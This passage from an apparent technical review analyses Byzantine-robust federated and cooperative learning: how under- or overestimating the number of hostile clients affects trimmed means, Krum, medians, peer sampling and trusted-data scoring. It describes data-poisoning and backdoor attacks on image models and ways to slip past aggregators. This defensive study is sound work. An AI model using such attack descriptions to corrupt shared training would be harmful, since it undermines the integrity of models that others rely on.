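With one attacker and groups of three, c is 0.4 and the probability is 0.03/0.41, or 7%. With two attackers, c is 0.1 and the probability is 0.045/0.14, or 32%. The miss rate is the same in both cases, but with two attackers the car tests many more contaminated groups for each clean one, so a larger share of the groups that pass are contaminated.

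The limit of seven draws reduces the risk somewhat, because the car sometimes gives up before a contaminated group passes.

| Compromised, out of 5 | Frames with a clean trio accepted | Frames with a contaminated trio accepted | Frames on own sensors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7% | 2% |
| 2 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| 3 or more | 0% | 30% | 70% |

With two attackers and the correct estimate of 0.4, the car draws one teammate at a time and accepts a hostile one in 3.4% of frames. The underestimate raises this to 21%, or about one frame per second at five frames a second. With three attackers, the car trusts no teammates if the estimate is correct, but is exposed to an attacker in 30% of frames if the estimate is 0.2. If each of those frames scored 39.7, as the undefended car did with one attacker, average precision would be 56.3, which is worse than the ego car alone. The real figure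 is probably higher, since an attack has to leave the detections fairly similar to pass the check. But average precision is also a poor measure of danger, because an attack that hides one car hardly changes it.

In a stable team, continuing the search now puts the car at risk. With three attackers, the car accepts a trio after 20 draws on average, or about three frames, and that trio always contains an attacker. If the car then stops checking, as ROBOSAC allows for stable teams, one missed detection gives the attacker lasting access.

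The real miss rate can be far above 5%, as it was for ROBOSAC when attackers invented objects. In those tests, Liu and colleagues found that ROBOSAC rejected attackers and honest teammates at nearly the same rate, between 1.6% and 1.9%. When the attacker hid objects instead, ROBOSAC rejected it 3.7% to 5.7% of the time and honest teammates 3.4% to 4.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues explain that ROBOSAC compares the whole set of detections, so a few false ones can leave the overall agreement above the threshold.

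If groups with and without attackers pass the check at similar rates, the accepted group is little better than a random one. About 60% of accepted trios then contain an attacker when there is one attacker, and 90% when there are two, compared with 20% and 40% of single teammates. Safety then depends almost entirely on group size, so an overestimate of η makes the car safer because it shrinks the group and leaves fewer teammates who could be hostile. Whether an underestimate is dangerous or only inefficient therefore depends on the miss rate for the current attack, which the defender usually doesn't know.

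### Drawing peers without checking them

Some systems draw a random group and use it without testing it. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) describes nodes that train a model together without a central server. In every round, each node requests the current models of s random peers and combines them with its own. It uses a robust aggregator, such as a trimmed mean, that tolerates up to k hostile models among the s + 1.

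Since no check removes a bad draw, k has to cover the worst draw that any honest node makes in the whole of training. With n nodes, f of them hostile, and T rounds, there are (n − f)T draws. El Mrini and colleagues choose s and k by simulation:

1. Take the total number of attackers, f̂, as known and list some candidate values of s.
2. For each s, simulate every draw of a full training run from the hypergeometric distribution and record the largest number of attackers in any of them.
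3. Repeat this several times and set k to the largest number seen.
4. Choose the smallest s for which k/(s + 1) stays below a chosen limit, which must be less than one half.

The effective adversarial fraction, k/(s + 1), can be much higher than the true fraction. In one example, 10 of 100 nodes are hostile, and each node contacts s = 15 peers in each of 200 training rounds. An average draw contains 1.5 attackers, but the worst of the 18,000 draws by honest nodes is likely to contain six or seven. With k set to 7, the aggregator has to tolerate 7 hostile models out of 16, or 44%, although only 10% of the nodes are hostile.

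The next table shows exactly what happens when the defender assumes 10 attackers and sets s = 15 and k = 7, but the true number is higher.

| True number of attackers, out of 100 | Attackers in an average draw | Expected number of draws with more than 7 | Chance that no draw has more than 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 12 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 15 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 20 | 3.0 | 31 | practically zero |

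El Mrini and colleagues prove that training converges, to within an error that depends on k/(s + 1), if no draw contains more than k attackers. They also show how to choose s and k so that this condition holds with high probability. Underestimating the number of attackers doesn't invalidate the first result, because the aggregator still works for any draw within its limit, but it is no longer highly likely that every draw stays within that limit. With 20 attackers, more than 99.8% of draws still do, but the proof requires all of them to.

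If a draw exceeds the limit, at least 8 of the 16 models are hostile, and the attackers can control what that node computes. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar design with a central server and says that no learning guarantee is possible once this happens. Training may still not collapse, because a single corrupted node may do little harm if its peers' aggregators reject its model in the next round.

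*GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that trained models on 300 nodes, 10% of them hostile, with a peer-sampling method that sometimes gave honest nodes more hostile peers than their aggregators could tolerate. A model trained on shopping records repeatedly recovered from these episodes, but one trained on handwritten digits never did.

### How much error the settings can absorb

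Overestimating the number of attackers mainly increases communication. To have at least a 97% chance that no honest node ever draws a hostile majority, each node needs to contact 14 peers if there are 10 attackers and 28 if there are 20. A defender who plans for 20 when there are 10 therefore doubles the number of models sent in every round. That may be acceptable in a small network, and it protects against an underestimate, which would almost certainly break the guarantee.

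Large networks can run with small draws of peers, but those settings leave little room for error in the estimated hostile fraction. El Mrini and colleagues' simulations suggest that with 100,000 nodes, 10% of them hostile, contacting 30 peers is enough to keep an honest majority in every draw for 200 rounds. By exact calculation, the chance of this is about 94%, but it falls to 41% if 12% of the nodes are hostile. An error of two percentage points matters this much because the nodes make 17.6 million draws over the 200 rounds, and every draw must have an honest majority.

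The simulation procedure can also make the settings look safer than they are. El Mrini and colleagues consider five or ten simulated runs enough in practice. But if a value of k fails in one training run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of five simulated runs will fail. Calculating the probability directly from the hypergeometric distribution, as in the table above, avoids this problem.

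Allouah and colleagues' design is more forgiving, partly because the server makes only one draw per round, instead of one for every honest node. They also choose the settings with a cautious bound. For a draw of s clients, the probability of getting at least x attackers is at most

exp[−s · D(x/s, f/n)],

where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] measures how far the fraction a is from the fraction b. In one of their experiments, 15 of 150 clients were hostile and training lasted 500 rounds. For a 99% guarantee, they sampled 26 clients per round and tolerated 11 attackers.

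The bound gives a 0.7% chance of ever exceeding 11, while the exact chance is about 0.001%. Because of this margin, the defence can tolerate a moderate underestimate. If 20 clients were hostile instead of 15, the probability that every draw stays within the limit would still be 99.8%. If 30 were hostile, it would be 69%. El Mrini and colleagues used simulation instead because a bound of this kind can require very large draws, but this also removed much of the protection against a wrong count.

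All these calculations assume that draws are uniformly random. In some networks, nodes learn about peers from one another, and Belal and colleagues point out that attackers can flood these exchanges with their own identifiers. Honest nodes then draw attackers more often than they would under uniform sampling, so a correct count can still lead to the wrong setting. El Mrini and colleagues reduce this risk by letting each node choose whom to ask, but each node must be able to sample uniformly from the whole network.

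In GRANITE, the system that Belal and colleagues propose, each node remembers every identifier it has encountered, so honest peers gradually make up their proper share of those it chooses. GRANITE then adjusts the tolerated number as the expected share of attackers falls. This calculation still requires knowing the total number of attackers or an upper limit on it.

Belal and colleagues also tested fixed tolerances under flooding, with 20 peers per node and 10% of the network hostile. Uniform draws would give each node two hostile peers on average. Nodes with a tolerance of four, twice that number, failed to converge. Those with a tolerance of eight learned slowly in the early rounds, when the attackers were most over-represented, but eventually performed about as well as nodes using the adaptive setting.

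## What a wrong estimate does to defences that combine everyone's reports

A server in federated learning often combines the reports of all its clients, including the hostile ones, and relies on the aggregation rule to limit the damage. A plain mean can't do this because a single faulty machine can skew it by any amount, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) points out. The table lists four common replacements for the mean.

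| Aggregator | Result for n reports | Uses f̂? |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, the average of the values left after dropping the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest | Yes |
| Krum | The one report with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f̂ − 2 nearest neighbours | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise median | For each parameter, the middle value | No |
| Geometric median | The point with the smallest total distance to all the reports | No |

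Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that keeps several low-scoring reports instead of one, also needs the maximum number of attackers in advance, according to *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*. SecMAS, the language-model defence described earlier, scores answers much as Krum does.

The coordinate-wise median does not use f̂, so a wrong estimate cannot affect it. It gives the same result as a trimmed mean with f̂ always set to the largest number of attackers that a trimmed mean can handle. With 20 reports, that number is 9, and the trimmed mean keeps only the middle two values of each parameter, whose average is the median.

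### Planning for too few attackers

Suppose seven honest clients each report 0 and three hostile clients each report M. With f̂ = 3, the trimmed mean drops all three Ms along with three zeros and returns 0. With f̂ = 2, it drops only two of each, leaving five zeros and one M, so the result is M/6. The attackers choose M, so they can move the result as far as they like.

More generally, when the honest clients report 0 and all f attackers report M, the trimmed mean returns M(f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂) for any f̂ below f. In the example, that is 0.3M with no trimming, M/4 with f̂ = 1 and M/6 with f̂ = 2. Trimming two from each end cuts the error by less than half, and the attackers can cancel the reduction by nearly doubling M. Even in a large team, with 100 attackers among 1,000 clients and f̂ = 80, the result is M/42, which still grows without limit as M increases.

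Both medians return 0 for the same ten reports, and Krum does too, even with f̂ = 0. But the attackers can defeat Krum at that setting by spreading out their reports. Suppose one of them reports M and the other two report 4M. With f̂ = 0, Krum scores each report by summing the squared distances to its eight nearest neighbours. An honest report's neighbours are six zeros, the M and one 4M, so it scores M² + 16M² = 17M². The neighbours of the report at M are seven zeros and one 4M, so it scores 7M² + 9M² = 16M². Krum picks the lowest score, which is M's. With f̂ at 1 or 2, three attackers can't do this as long as the honest reports are identical. In this example, an underestimate of one ruins the trimmed mean, while Krum fails only when the estimate is too low by three.

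### Measuring an aggregator's error

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a standard way to compare aggregators. An aggregator A is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible reports x₁, …, xₙ and every group S of n − f of them,

‖A(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the mean of the reports in S. The group S stands for the honest agents. The condition covers every such group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. In words, the squared distance between the result and the honest mean is at most κ times the variance of the honest reports. With κ = 0.25, for example, the result is never more than half a standard deviation from the honest mean.

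In the ten-client example, the honest reports are identical, so their variance is zero and the condition requires a result of exactly 0, however large κ is. The trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 returns M/6, so it fails. Chen and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, for any f̂, there is an aggregator that tolerates f̂ attackers but is not (f, κ)-robust for any f > f̂, whatever the value of κ.

The theorem proves only that such an aggregator exists, and the trimmed mean is one. Some other aggregators still work when f exceeds f̂. The medians satisfy the condition for any f below n/2, so a server using a median chosen for two attackers would still have a guarantee against three.

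### Planning for too many attackers

An overestimate can't make the error unlimited. Chen and colleagues prove that an aggregator that tolerates f̂ attackers also tolerates any smaller number, with the same κ or a lower one. But they also prove that κ can't be lower than

f̂ / (n − f − f̂),

which grows with f̂.

The proof relies on the ambiguity described earlier, where the same reports fit two different numbers of attackers. Suppose 20 clients send 15 zeros and five ones, and the aggregator tolerates five attackers. The ones may all come from attackers, which would make the honest reports identical, so the aggregator has to return exactly 0.

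Now suppose there are only two attackers and both sent 0. The 18 honest clients sent 13 zeros and five ones, so their mean is 5/18, or 0.28. The aggregator receives the same reports as before and still returns 0. Its squared error is (5/18)² and the honest variance is (5/18)(13/18), so κ must be at least 5/13, or 0.385. The attackers sent the same value as most honest clients, and the error comes from ignoring the five honest clients who sent 1.

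The next table gives the lower bound for 20 clients with two attackers and the proven upper bounds for two aggregators. Allouah and colleagues derived the trimmed mean's upper bound for f = f̂, but it also holds when there are fewer than f̂ attackers.

| f̂, when f = 2 and n = 20 | Lowest possible κ | Same, as an error in honest standard deviations | Proved upper limit on κ, trimmed mean | Proved upper limit on κ, Krum with mixing |
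|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 0.385 | 0.62 | 4.5 | 32 |
| 7 | 0.636 | 0.80 | 15 | 53 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 149 | 84 |

Small teams have less room for error. With one attacker among five clients, raising f̂ from 1 to 2, the highest possible setting, triples the lower bound from 0.33 to 1. With 100 attackers among 1,000 clients, raising f̂ from 100 to 120 increases it only from 0.125 to 0.154.

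Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that, even without attackers, the worst-case error increases with the number of attackers that the aggregator can tolerate. For 20 clients, the lower bound on this error is 0.11 at f̂ = 2 and 0.82 at f̂ = 9.

### How close an aggregator can get to the bound

The last column of the table comes from a two-step aggregator that Chen and colleagues use to show that their lower bound has the right form:

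1. Replace each report with the average of the n − f̂ reports closest to it, counting itself. Allouah and colleagues, who proposed this step, call it nearest-neighbour mixing.
2. Apply Krum to the averages.

Used on its own, Krum has a proved limit of κ = 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂), which never falls below 6. Krum returns a single report, and even an honest report usually differs from the honest mean. The version that Chen and colleagues analyse scores each report by its distances to its n − f̂ nearest neighbours. At least n − f − f̂ of those neighbours must be honest, which gives the denominator. A report very far from the honest mean would also be far from these honest neighbours, so it would score higher than an honest report and Krum wouldn't choose it.

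Mixing brings the reports closer together before Krum chooses one. Chen and colleagues prove that it changes an aggregator's coefficient from κ to at most 12f̂(κ + 1)/(n − f). For Krum, this gives at most 84f̂/(n − f − f̂), which is 84 times the lower bound. The best achievable κ is therefore within a constant factor of f̂/(n − f − f̂).

That constant is too large for the formula to guide a choice between aggregators. In the table, the trimmed mean has the better guarantee until f̂ reaches 9, although its formula has the wrong form for large f̂. The limits for Krum with mixing are also too loose to prove that it gets worse between f̂ = 2 and f̂ = 9. The trimmed mean's limits are just tight enough to prove this, since its κ is at most 0.84 at f̂ = 2 and at least 1.0 at f̂ = 9.

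### Errors over a whole training run

Chen and colleagues also study complete training runs, because a small error in one round might matter little if later rounds corrected it. In these runs, every client takes several training steps per round.

For underestimates, they construct a case in which training never settles. The model has one parameter, and every honest client's loss is lowest when it is 0. The attackers upload a larger value each round, and the trimmed mean only partly removes their effect. With ten clients, three attackers and an estimate of f̂ = 2, the parameter is at least t/6 after t rounds, for any starting value and any constant step size.

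An overestimate causes a limited error, but more training doesn't remove it. Suppose again that 2 of 20 clients are hostile and that f̂ = 5. Five honest clients have data that favour a parameter of −1, the other 13 have data that favour 0, and the attackers behave as if their data also favoured 0. The best value for the honest clients as a group is −0.28. In every round, an aggregator that tolerates five attackers has to ignore the five clients that favour −1, so training converges to 0.

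The remaining error depends on how much the honest clients disagree. Let G² be the upper limit on the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient (the direction and size of the model change computed from its data) and the honest mean. The squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is zero at the best model, but in the worst case it stays at or above f̂G²/(n − f − f̂) in the long run, unless the step size leaves the model at its starting point. Chen and colleagues also prove an upper limit of 90κG². For a simpler procedure, in which clients send one exact gradient per round, Allouah and colleagues prove an upper limit of 4κG².

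If all honest clients send the same gradient, G is zero and an overestimate does no harm under these bounds. But real clients usually calculate gradients from small random batches of data, so their reports differ even when their data are alike, and discarding reports loses information. If the differences are independent and normally distributed, the median of 20 honest reports is about as precise as the mean of 14.

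### Accuracy with the wrong setting

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so random guessing scores 10%. They divided 50,000 training images among 16 clients. Either none of the clients was hostile or four were, and the hostile clients uploaded random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. The table shows percent accuracy when the clients had very different mixes of classes and when they had similar ones.

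| f̂ | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, different data | 4 attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 6 | 45.3 | 77.9 | 47.7 | 74.4 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

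With four attackers, underestimating their number by one lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points, while overestimating by one lowered it by at most 5. Overestimating by three lowered accuracy by 2 points when the clients had similar data and by 11 when their data differed. Chen and colleagues give a single accuracy for each setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

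The collapse at f̂ = 3 is striking because this attack gets past the trimming in few parameters. Each hostile value is equally likely to be positive or negative, so if all four are more extreme than the honest values, trimming three from each end fails only when all four have the same sign, which happens in one parameter out of eight. Corrupting an eighth of the parameters in every round was apparently enough to ruin most of the training.

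When the clients' data differed and no client was hostile, the first few increases in f̂ did most of the damage. Setting f̂ to 2 already caused a 12.6-point drop. If only two of the 16 clients have many pictures of ships, their updates may be the most extreme in the parameters used to recognise ships, and trimming two from each end would remove them.

With different data and f̂ = 4, accuracy was higher with four attackers (54.6) than with none (48.5), even though the worst-case bound on κ rises from 0.33 to 0.5. This is probably because trimming always removes eight values per parameter. Without attackers, all eight come from honest agents, but when four attackers send extreme numbers, about half of the removed values are theirs.

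*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* recommends assuming a small share of attackers, such as 5% to 10%, when few are expected, and describes the effect on convergence as almost none. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, f̂ = 1, an assumed share of 6%, lowered performance by 0.8 points with similar data, which fits that description, but by 3.3 points with different data.

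### Other aggregators and other attacks

An overestimate hurts some aggregators more than others. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, compared results with f̂ set to the true number of attackers and to the largest possible number, just under half the clients. The trimmed mean and Krum did poorly against some attacks. Wang and colleagues' own aggregator, TQ, did about as well with the largest setting as with the true one.

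TQ starts from a rough estimate of the honest mean and repeatedly moves it towards the reports within some radius, ignoring the rest. f̂ affects only the radius, which is √((n − f̂)/f̂) times the standard deviation of the honest reports once the estimate is close to the honest mean. With 20 clients, that is 3 standard deviations for f̂ = 2 and 1.1 for f̂ = 9.

TQ may perform so well because a smaller radius doesn't force it to discard a fixed number of reports. In a model with many parameters, independent honest reports tend to lie at nearly the same distance from their mean, about one standard deviation, so even a radius of 1.1 can include most of them. The theory doesn't account for this, and the coefficient that Wang and colleagues prove for TQ rises from 1.0 to about 359 between those two settings.

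The attack also matters. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The attackers added a small pattern to some of their training pictures and changed the labels, so that the finished model would misclassify any picture with that pattern. The next table shows how often the attack succeeded, with ranges covering two ways of distributing the data.

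| Aggregator | 4 attackers of 20 | 8 attackers of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 99% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean, f̂ = f | 98% | 100% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 40–47% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 15% | 96% |
| Multi-Krum, f̂ = f | 8% | 8% |

With four attackers, the trimmed mean was correctly set to f̂ = 4 but did almost nothing to stop the attack. The coordinate-wise median, which corresponds to f̂ = 9, cut the attack's success by more than half, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 91% for both. Overestimating the number of attackers by five would therefore probably have worked better than using the correct number. Backdoor updates don't have to be extreme in every parameter, so trimming four values from each end can leave many of the attackers' values in the average. Trimming more leaves only values near the middle.

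Chen and colleagues recommend an exact estimate because it minimises their worst-case bound for attacks on overall accuracy. They don't cover targeted attacks such as backdoors, and Karakulev and colleagues' results suggest that the recommendation doesn't apply to those attacks.

Karakulev and colleagues also kept the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum set for eight attackers while the true number ranged from zero to eight. The trimmed mean didn't block the backdoor. Multi-Krum blocked it at every number of attackers they tried, so overestimating by up to six did little to weaken its protection against the backdoor.

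Few comparisons of aggregators vary the setting in this way. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), for example, sets the trimming fraction to the true fraction of malicious clients and also bases Krum's setting on the true fraction. Such comparisons show how aggregators perform when the true fraction is known, so they may overstate how well those aggregators would perform with an estimate from a few probes.

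### When an underestimate does little harm

The fatal examples assume that attackers can send any value, but some can't or don't. In a label-poisoning attack, a client trains normally on wrongly labelled data, which limits how far its update can stray. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that under such attacks the plain mean has a lower error than leading robust aggregators if the clients' data differ enough. The plain mean is a trimmed mean with f̂ = 0, the largest possible underestimate. It does better because it keeps updates from honest clients with unusual data, which robust aggregators tend to discard.

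Reports are also bounded when agents vote on an answer or send probabilities. Suppose ten agents each give the probability that a certain wrong answer is correct. Seven honest agents say 0 and three attackers say 1. With f̂ = 2, the trimmed mean is 1/6, so the team still rejects the wrong answer. It would also reject it using the plain mean, which is 0.3.

The outcome changes if the honest agents are unsure. If each of them gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.45, that answer's trimmed mean is 0.45 with f̂ = 3 but 0.54 with f̂ = 2, so the team accepts it if it uses the lower estimate. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) analyses aggregators that average models' answers and finds that their error is small if the honest answers are similar or if the most probable answer is far ahead of the next. The honest agents agree equally closely in both versions of the example, but the correct answer's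 lead of 0.55 to 0.45 in the second version is too small to absorb an underestimate of one attacker, while its lead in the first is large enough.

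## Choosing a safe setting, or a defence that needs no estimate

A trimmed mean can fail completely if its setting is too low, but it loses only some accuracy if the setting is too high. Using the best guess as the setting is therefore risky. Suppose 2 of 20 clients are compromised, and the server tests five clients and finds them all clean. The best guess is f̂ = 0, which turns the trimmed mean into a plain mean with no protection. The 95% upper limit after five clean tests is 8, which is a much safer setting.

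The upper limit suits defences that fail when f̂ is too low. If its check is reliable, ROBOSAC doesn't need the upper limit, because an underestimate then only wastes draws.

### What a clean sample buys

Chen and colleagues proved that any aggregator that tolerates f̂ attackers has an error coefficient κ of at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). The table applies this bound to the 20 clients, two of them compromised, when every test comes back clean and the tests are always accurate.

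| Clean tests | Chance that all are clean | f̂ (95% upper limit) | Lowest possible κ | Same, as an error in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 8 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 41% | 5 | 0.385 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 24% | 3 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 15% | 2 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 3% | 1 | no guarantee | no limit |
| None, f known | – | 2 | 0.125 | 0.35 |

Going from five tests to ten cuts the bound by three quarters, and twelve clean tests give the same setting as knowing f. After sixteen clean tests the limit is 1, which is too low, so the trimmed mean fails. This failure happens 3% of the time, which is within the 5% risk the server accepted.

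Some defences can't use a cautious setting. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) points out that Bulyan, which filters the reports before taking a median-like average, tolerates attackers only if they make up less than a quarter of the clients. With 20 clients it can handle at most four attackers, so five clean tests aren't enough to justify using it.

The sample won't always be clean. Five tests find at least one of the two attackers 45% of the time, and the upper limit then rises to 12 or more. Even if the server expels the attacker it found, up to 11 of the other 19 clients could be hostile, which is too many for any aggregator. Ten tests always leave a usable setting in this example. After the server expels any attackers it found, f̂ for the remaining clients is 3 if the tests found none, 5 if they found one and 6 if they found both. The setting is highest when the tests found both,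 although no attackers remain, because the tests can't rule out others among the remaining clients.

If the tests never err, the server could average only the clients that passed. The mean of five randomly chosen honest reports has an expected squared error of 0.15 times the honest variance, and the mean of ten has 0.05. These are expected errors and the table gives worst-case bounds, so the comparison isn't exact, but it favours the plain mean. But a single attacker who stayed dormant during the tests can ruin a plain mean, while an aggregator set to 3 or 8 would tolerate both attackers.

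### Adding up the ways to fail

The defence can fail because the estimate is too low, or it can fail even when its setting is adequate. If the estimate is too low with probability at most δ₁, and the defence fails at an adequate setting with probability at most δ₂, the total probability of failure is at most δ₁ + δ₂. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, use the general form of this rule, which holds for any number of possible failures, whether or not they are independent.

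In a network of 100 nodes that train together by contacting random peers, twelve clean tests give a 95% upper limit of 20 attackers. If there are 20 attackers and each node contacts 28 peers per round, the chance that no honest node draws a hostile majority in 200 rounds is at least 97%, and it is higher with fewer attackers. The total risk is therefore at most 5% + 3% = 8%.

Reducing δ₁ raises the setting. For the 20 clients, the 99% limit after ten clean tests is 5 instead of 3, which nearly doubles the lowest possible κ to 0.385. After five clean tests the 99% limit is 10, which no aggregator can tolerate. The defender should choose the confidence level before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards to get a convenient setting makes the stated risk meaningless.

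The sum is valid even if the two failures tend to happen together, but δ₂ has to apply to the setting the defence uses. Designers usually calculate it for a setting fixed in advance. If the server sets f̂ from the same reports it then combines, the reports that produce a low setting may also be the ones on which that setting fails. If each of nine settings fails in 1% of rounds when fixed in advance, a rule that chooses among them after seeing the reports could fail in up to 9% of rounds.

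In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) found a mistake of this kind in the published proof for Zeno, a 2019 defence that scores clients' updates on a validation sample. Zeno's server draws a new sample each round and uses it to choose the update. The proof treats the new model's loss on that sample as an unbiased measure of its true loss, but it is biased because the server chose the update for doing well on that sample. The bias can be large. If ten equally good models receive scores with independent, normally distributed errors, the best score is on average 1.5 standard deviations too good.

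Problems from reusing the same reports for the estimate and the defence can be avoided by using separate reports for each, or by choosing an aggregator whose guarantee holds for every possible set of reports, such as one that satisfies the κ condition. Reuse then does no harm as long as f̂ is at least f, though attackers can still try to lower f̂ through the reports they send.

### When another probe is worth its cost

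The server has to run a probe only once, but an overestimate can reduce accuracy in every round. In Chen and colleagues' image experiment, this loss of accuracy was much larger when the clients' data differed. A server that is about to train for hundreds of rounds on very different clients should therefore usually test all of them first. If the clients' data are alike, it can stop testing much sooner.

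Since the limit f̂ is a whole number, an extra clean test doesn't always lower it. When ten of 20 clients have tested clean, an eleventh clean test leaves f̂ at 3 and a twelfth lowers it to 2, so the server should either stop at ten tests or run twelve.

A poor test also limits what more probing can achieve. If the test misses half of all attackers, the upper limit is still 4 after all 20 clients have passed once. Testing everyone a second time lowers the limit to 2 if the misses are independent, but leaves it at 4 if the test misses the same attackers each time.

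### Rules that don't use the number

The coordinate-wise median is in effect a trimmed mean with the highest possible setting, so for 20 clients with two attackers its κ can't be below 1.0. Five clean tests give a setting of 8 and a bound of 0.8, which is little better than using the median without testing anyone.

Medians are inaccurate even when nobody attacks, and Chen and colleagues list a coefficient of 1 for the geometric median in that case. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training with median-type rules can fail to converge without attackers, even when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. For example, if each honest client reports 0 in 60% of rounds and 1 in the other 40%, the mean is 0.4, but with many clients the median is almost always 0, so the model almost never moves.

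Some rules require knowledge of how honest reports vary instead of the number of attackers. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes a filter built around a median report, with an error bound that depends on the noise in honest reports. Karakulev and colleagues treat each client's honesty as unknown and choose the average update that best explains the reports, after weighing the possibilities that each client is honest or compromised. Their rule requires a statistical model of the updates but not the number of attackers, which can vary over time.

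In practice the setting may matter less than the worst-case theory suggests. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested five estimators that need an assumed corruption level, varying that level from 1% to 46% on data that was 20% corrupted. The assumed level barely affected four of them, including a trimmed mean. The fifth got worse when the level was too low. One of the four removes suspicious points in repeated passes until a test no longer detects corruption, so a low setting only adds passes. The trimmed mean has no such test, and it probably did well at low settings because the corrupted points it failed to trim weren't extreme enough to do much harm.

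### Scoring agents against trusted data

A server with a small trusted dataset can evaluate clients without assuming that most are honest. In ByGARS, an early example by Regatti and colleagues, the server computes a gradient on its own data and takes the dot product of that gradient with each client's. The result is positive if the two point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. A running average of these dot products becomes the client's reputation score, which the server uses as the client's weight in the update.

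The scores can be negative, so the server can use the gradients from some attackers. If a client always sends its true gradient with the sign reversed, its score becomes negative, and multiplying the gradient by the score restores the correct direction. In tests with eight clients and 250 trusted images, training worked as well when all eight clients reversed their gradients as it did with no attack.

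Regatti and colleagues prove convergence only for a simple class of loss functions and for attackers who multiply their true gradients by a random factor whose distribution never changes. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who behaves well at first and attacks later. The faster version of ByGARS also failed when four of the eight clients sent the honest average plus a small, carefully chosen error, because such a report points in nearly the right direction and so gets a good score.

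FLTrust, from about the same time, also scores clients by direction. BANT, from Molodtsov and colleagues, instead scores each client by how much its gradient would reduce the loss on the trusted data. Clients whose gradients would increase the loss get no weight in that round. BANT needs only one honest client, and the set of attackers can change from round to round. The number of attackers affects the speed of training, but the user doesn't have to specify it. With f attackers among n clients, the term in the error bound that shrinks with more training is proportional to n/(n − f), so it is ten times as large with nine attackers among ten clients as with none.

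Shestakov and colleagues' Grad-BANT, the newest of these methods, again compares directions. It scores each client by how well its gradient matches the trusted one, minus a penalty for length, because a very long step can overshoot even if it points the right way. Clients send compressed gradients to save bandwidth. The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, that each method reached on CIFAR-10 with ten clients.

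| Attack and share of attackers | Plain mean | FLTrust | Zeno | Grad-BANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 76.7 | 91.9 | 91.0 |
| Wrong labels, 60% | 27.6 | 70.4 | 36.1 | 86.2 |
| Reversed gradients, 60% | 33.1 | 59.4 | 85.9 | 87.8 |
| Random gradients, 40% | 13.2 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 62.0 |
| Small shifts within the honest spread, 60% | 14.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 53.9 |
| Honest average reversed, 70% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 82.7 |

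No rule based on a median or trimming has a guarantee with 60% or 70% attackers, so these results are impressive. Small shifts are still the hardest attack for Grad-BANT, as they were for ByGARS. TS-minimum-grad, another method in the comparison, did much better than Grad-BANT against small shifts (88.2) and random gradients (90.1).

The trusted data have to resemble the clients' data. Shestakov and colleagues' error bound includes a term for the mismatch, and more training doesn't remove that term. In their tests with 60% of clients using wrong labels, 1,500 trusted images covering all ten classes gave a final accuracy of 83.5%. Accuracy fell to 63.6% with images from only five classes, and to 10.2%, about the same as guessing, with images from two.

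The size of the trusted set seems to matter less, but only when judged by the best accuracy during training. With 100 trusted images, the best accuracy was 84.4% and the final accuracy was 68.3%. A server has to decide when to stop training, so the best figures in the table may be somewhat optimistic.

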